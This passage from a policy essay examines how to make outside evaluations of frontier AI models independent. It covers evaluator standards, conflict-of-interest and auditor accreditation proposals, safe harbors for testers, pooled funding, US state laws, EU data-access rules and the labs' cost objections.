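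AEF-1, a standard that Conrad Stosz and others published in 2025, mainly protects the evaluator's work and text. In Adan and colleagues' summary, evaluators need adequate access to the model, computing power and time, and should control the evaluation's scope, its methods and how they present the results. They should also be open about their methods. OpenAI's November agreements would meet parts of this standard, since Transluce controls the text of its report apart from redactions. The agreements do worse on scope, because METR accepted a narrower task than it had proposed.

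Adan and colleagues object that AEF-1 assumes that evaluators already have enough access to be assessed. They studied 12 evaluations of AI in Africa and found that teams that designed their own tests but relied on others for models or computing never had more than partial independence. The sample is small, and the researchers set their own criteria for independence. But the finding fits the position of METR and Transluce, which write their own tests and run them on what OpenAI provides.

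Conflict-of-interest rules address payment, and they could also limit a lab's choice of outside researchers. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose in *Frontier AI Auditing* that auditors disclose all financial relationships and observe a waiting period when they move between a lab and an audit firm, in either direction. They also propose standard terms to stop labs from shopping for a favourable auditor. OpenAI negotiated separately with each of its four partners, so an evaluator that asked for too much risked losing the work to one that asked for less. Standard terms would remove much of that pressure.

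The waiting periods and standard terms would probably achieve more than the disclosure rule. Telling peer reviewers about authors' conflicts of interest hardly changed the scores they gave, and medicine's authorship rules failed largely because nobody enforced them. Brundage and colleagues therefore want a body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of American public companies. Several of them work at METR, Apollo or Transluce, which could gain business from mandatory audits but would also be bound by the rules.

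Legal protection for uninvited testers takes the choice of researcher away from the lab. A researcher who now tests a model without permission risks losing their account or facing legal threats. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) recommend "safe harbors" in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* to protect people who test in good faith. Brundage and colleagues would limit the protection to testers who follow established practices, so that it doesn't excuse real attacks.

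A safe harbor is the closest equivalent to letting any doctor run a trial of a marketed drug, and it is probably the cheapest of these proposals. It lets researchers publish unwelcome results about a released model but, like outside testing generally, doesn't give them access to the lab's training records or internal models.

Someone other than the lab could also choose or pay the evaluators. An article in Tech Policy Press proposes that AI companies pay into a common fund for assessments, starting with money from the Frontier Model Forum, the leading labs' industry body. Heiss and Freiling suggest that independent agencies distribute platforms' money to researchers. In the invented example of ten researchers, pooled money caused no bias. But a fund controlled by the labs' own association might choose the evaluators the labs would have chosen anyway, so who sits on the fund's committee matters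 more than where its money comes from.

American states have begun to pass laws on outside evaluation of AI, and Kalkar and colleagues describe several. In September 2026 California created an official designation for evaluators who can show expertise, independence and documented methods, but a lab can choose whichever designated evaluator it prefers, or none. Connecticut's pilot leaves labs less choice, because the state selects up to five organisations to assess AI systems against standards it sets. A bill in Congress would require assessments of the largest developers every six months by federally licensed evaluators. Licensing would exclude unqualified evaluators, but labs could still choose the licensed evaluator they preferred unless someone else assigned one.

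The EU has tried the most direct remedy for companies' control of data, which is a legal right of access. Its Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to give data to researchers whom the authorities have vetted. According to Heiss and Freiling, early findings show that many platforms have interpreted the criteria narrowly, or rejected and delayed applications without clear reasons. A legal right to data is better than needing a company's permission, but it still requires a regulator willing to enforce it.

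### What the labs say it would cost

The Frontier Model Forum, the labs' association, accepts in its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) that outside assessment can confirm safety claims and add independence. But it says such assessment should be secure and used "where appropriate" to support the labs' own testing. The labs worry mainly about leaks of trade secrets and of information that would help attackers, and about the demands on their staff.

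Brundage and colleagues agree that much of this information should stay confidential. They propose letting a few members of an audit team see the most sensitive material on site, under a strict non-disclosure agreement. The lab's board and sometimes a regulator would receive the full report, and the public would get a summary. This addresses the worry about leaks better than it serves the public's interest, because readers of the summary would have to trust people who have seen more than they have. It is still better than OpenAI's arrangement with Transluce, which doesn't guarantee any outside body a copy of the full report.

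Independence can also be expensive for the evaluators. The Meta group refused the company's money and paid for its own assistants and press advisers, which Wagner said many researchers elsewhere could not have done. A rule that evaluators must accept nothing from labs would favour rich universities and organisations with wealthy donors, unless a common fund paid for the other evaluators.

Not every system needs this much scrutiny. Kalkar and colleagues, who support independent verification, say that the same model might need it when used to screen job applicants but not when used to draft emails. They also say that a finding should apply only to the version the evaluators tested, so a lab that updates its models often would need repeated assessments. That could be a heavy burden for a small developer, and the Illinois audit requirement applies only to large developers.

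The hardest drawback to avoid is that most current arrangements are voluntary, so each added condition gives a lab another reason to invite nobody, as METR and Redwood feared. A strict standard could then leave the public knowing less than a lax one. This objection loses most of its force once the law requires an audit, because a lab that dislikes the terms can no longer decline. Until then, evaluators have to decide how much they will give up for access, and safe harbors are the only proposal here that doesn't depend on the lab's invitation.
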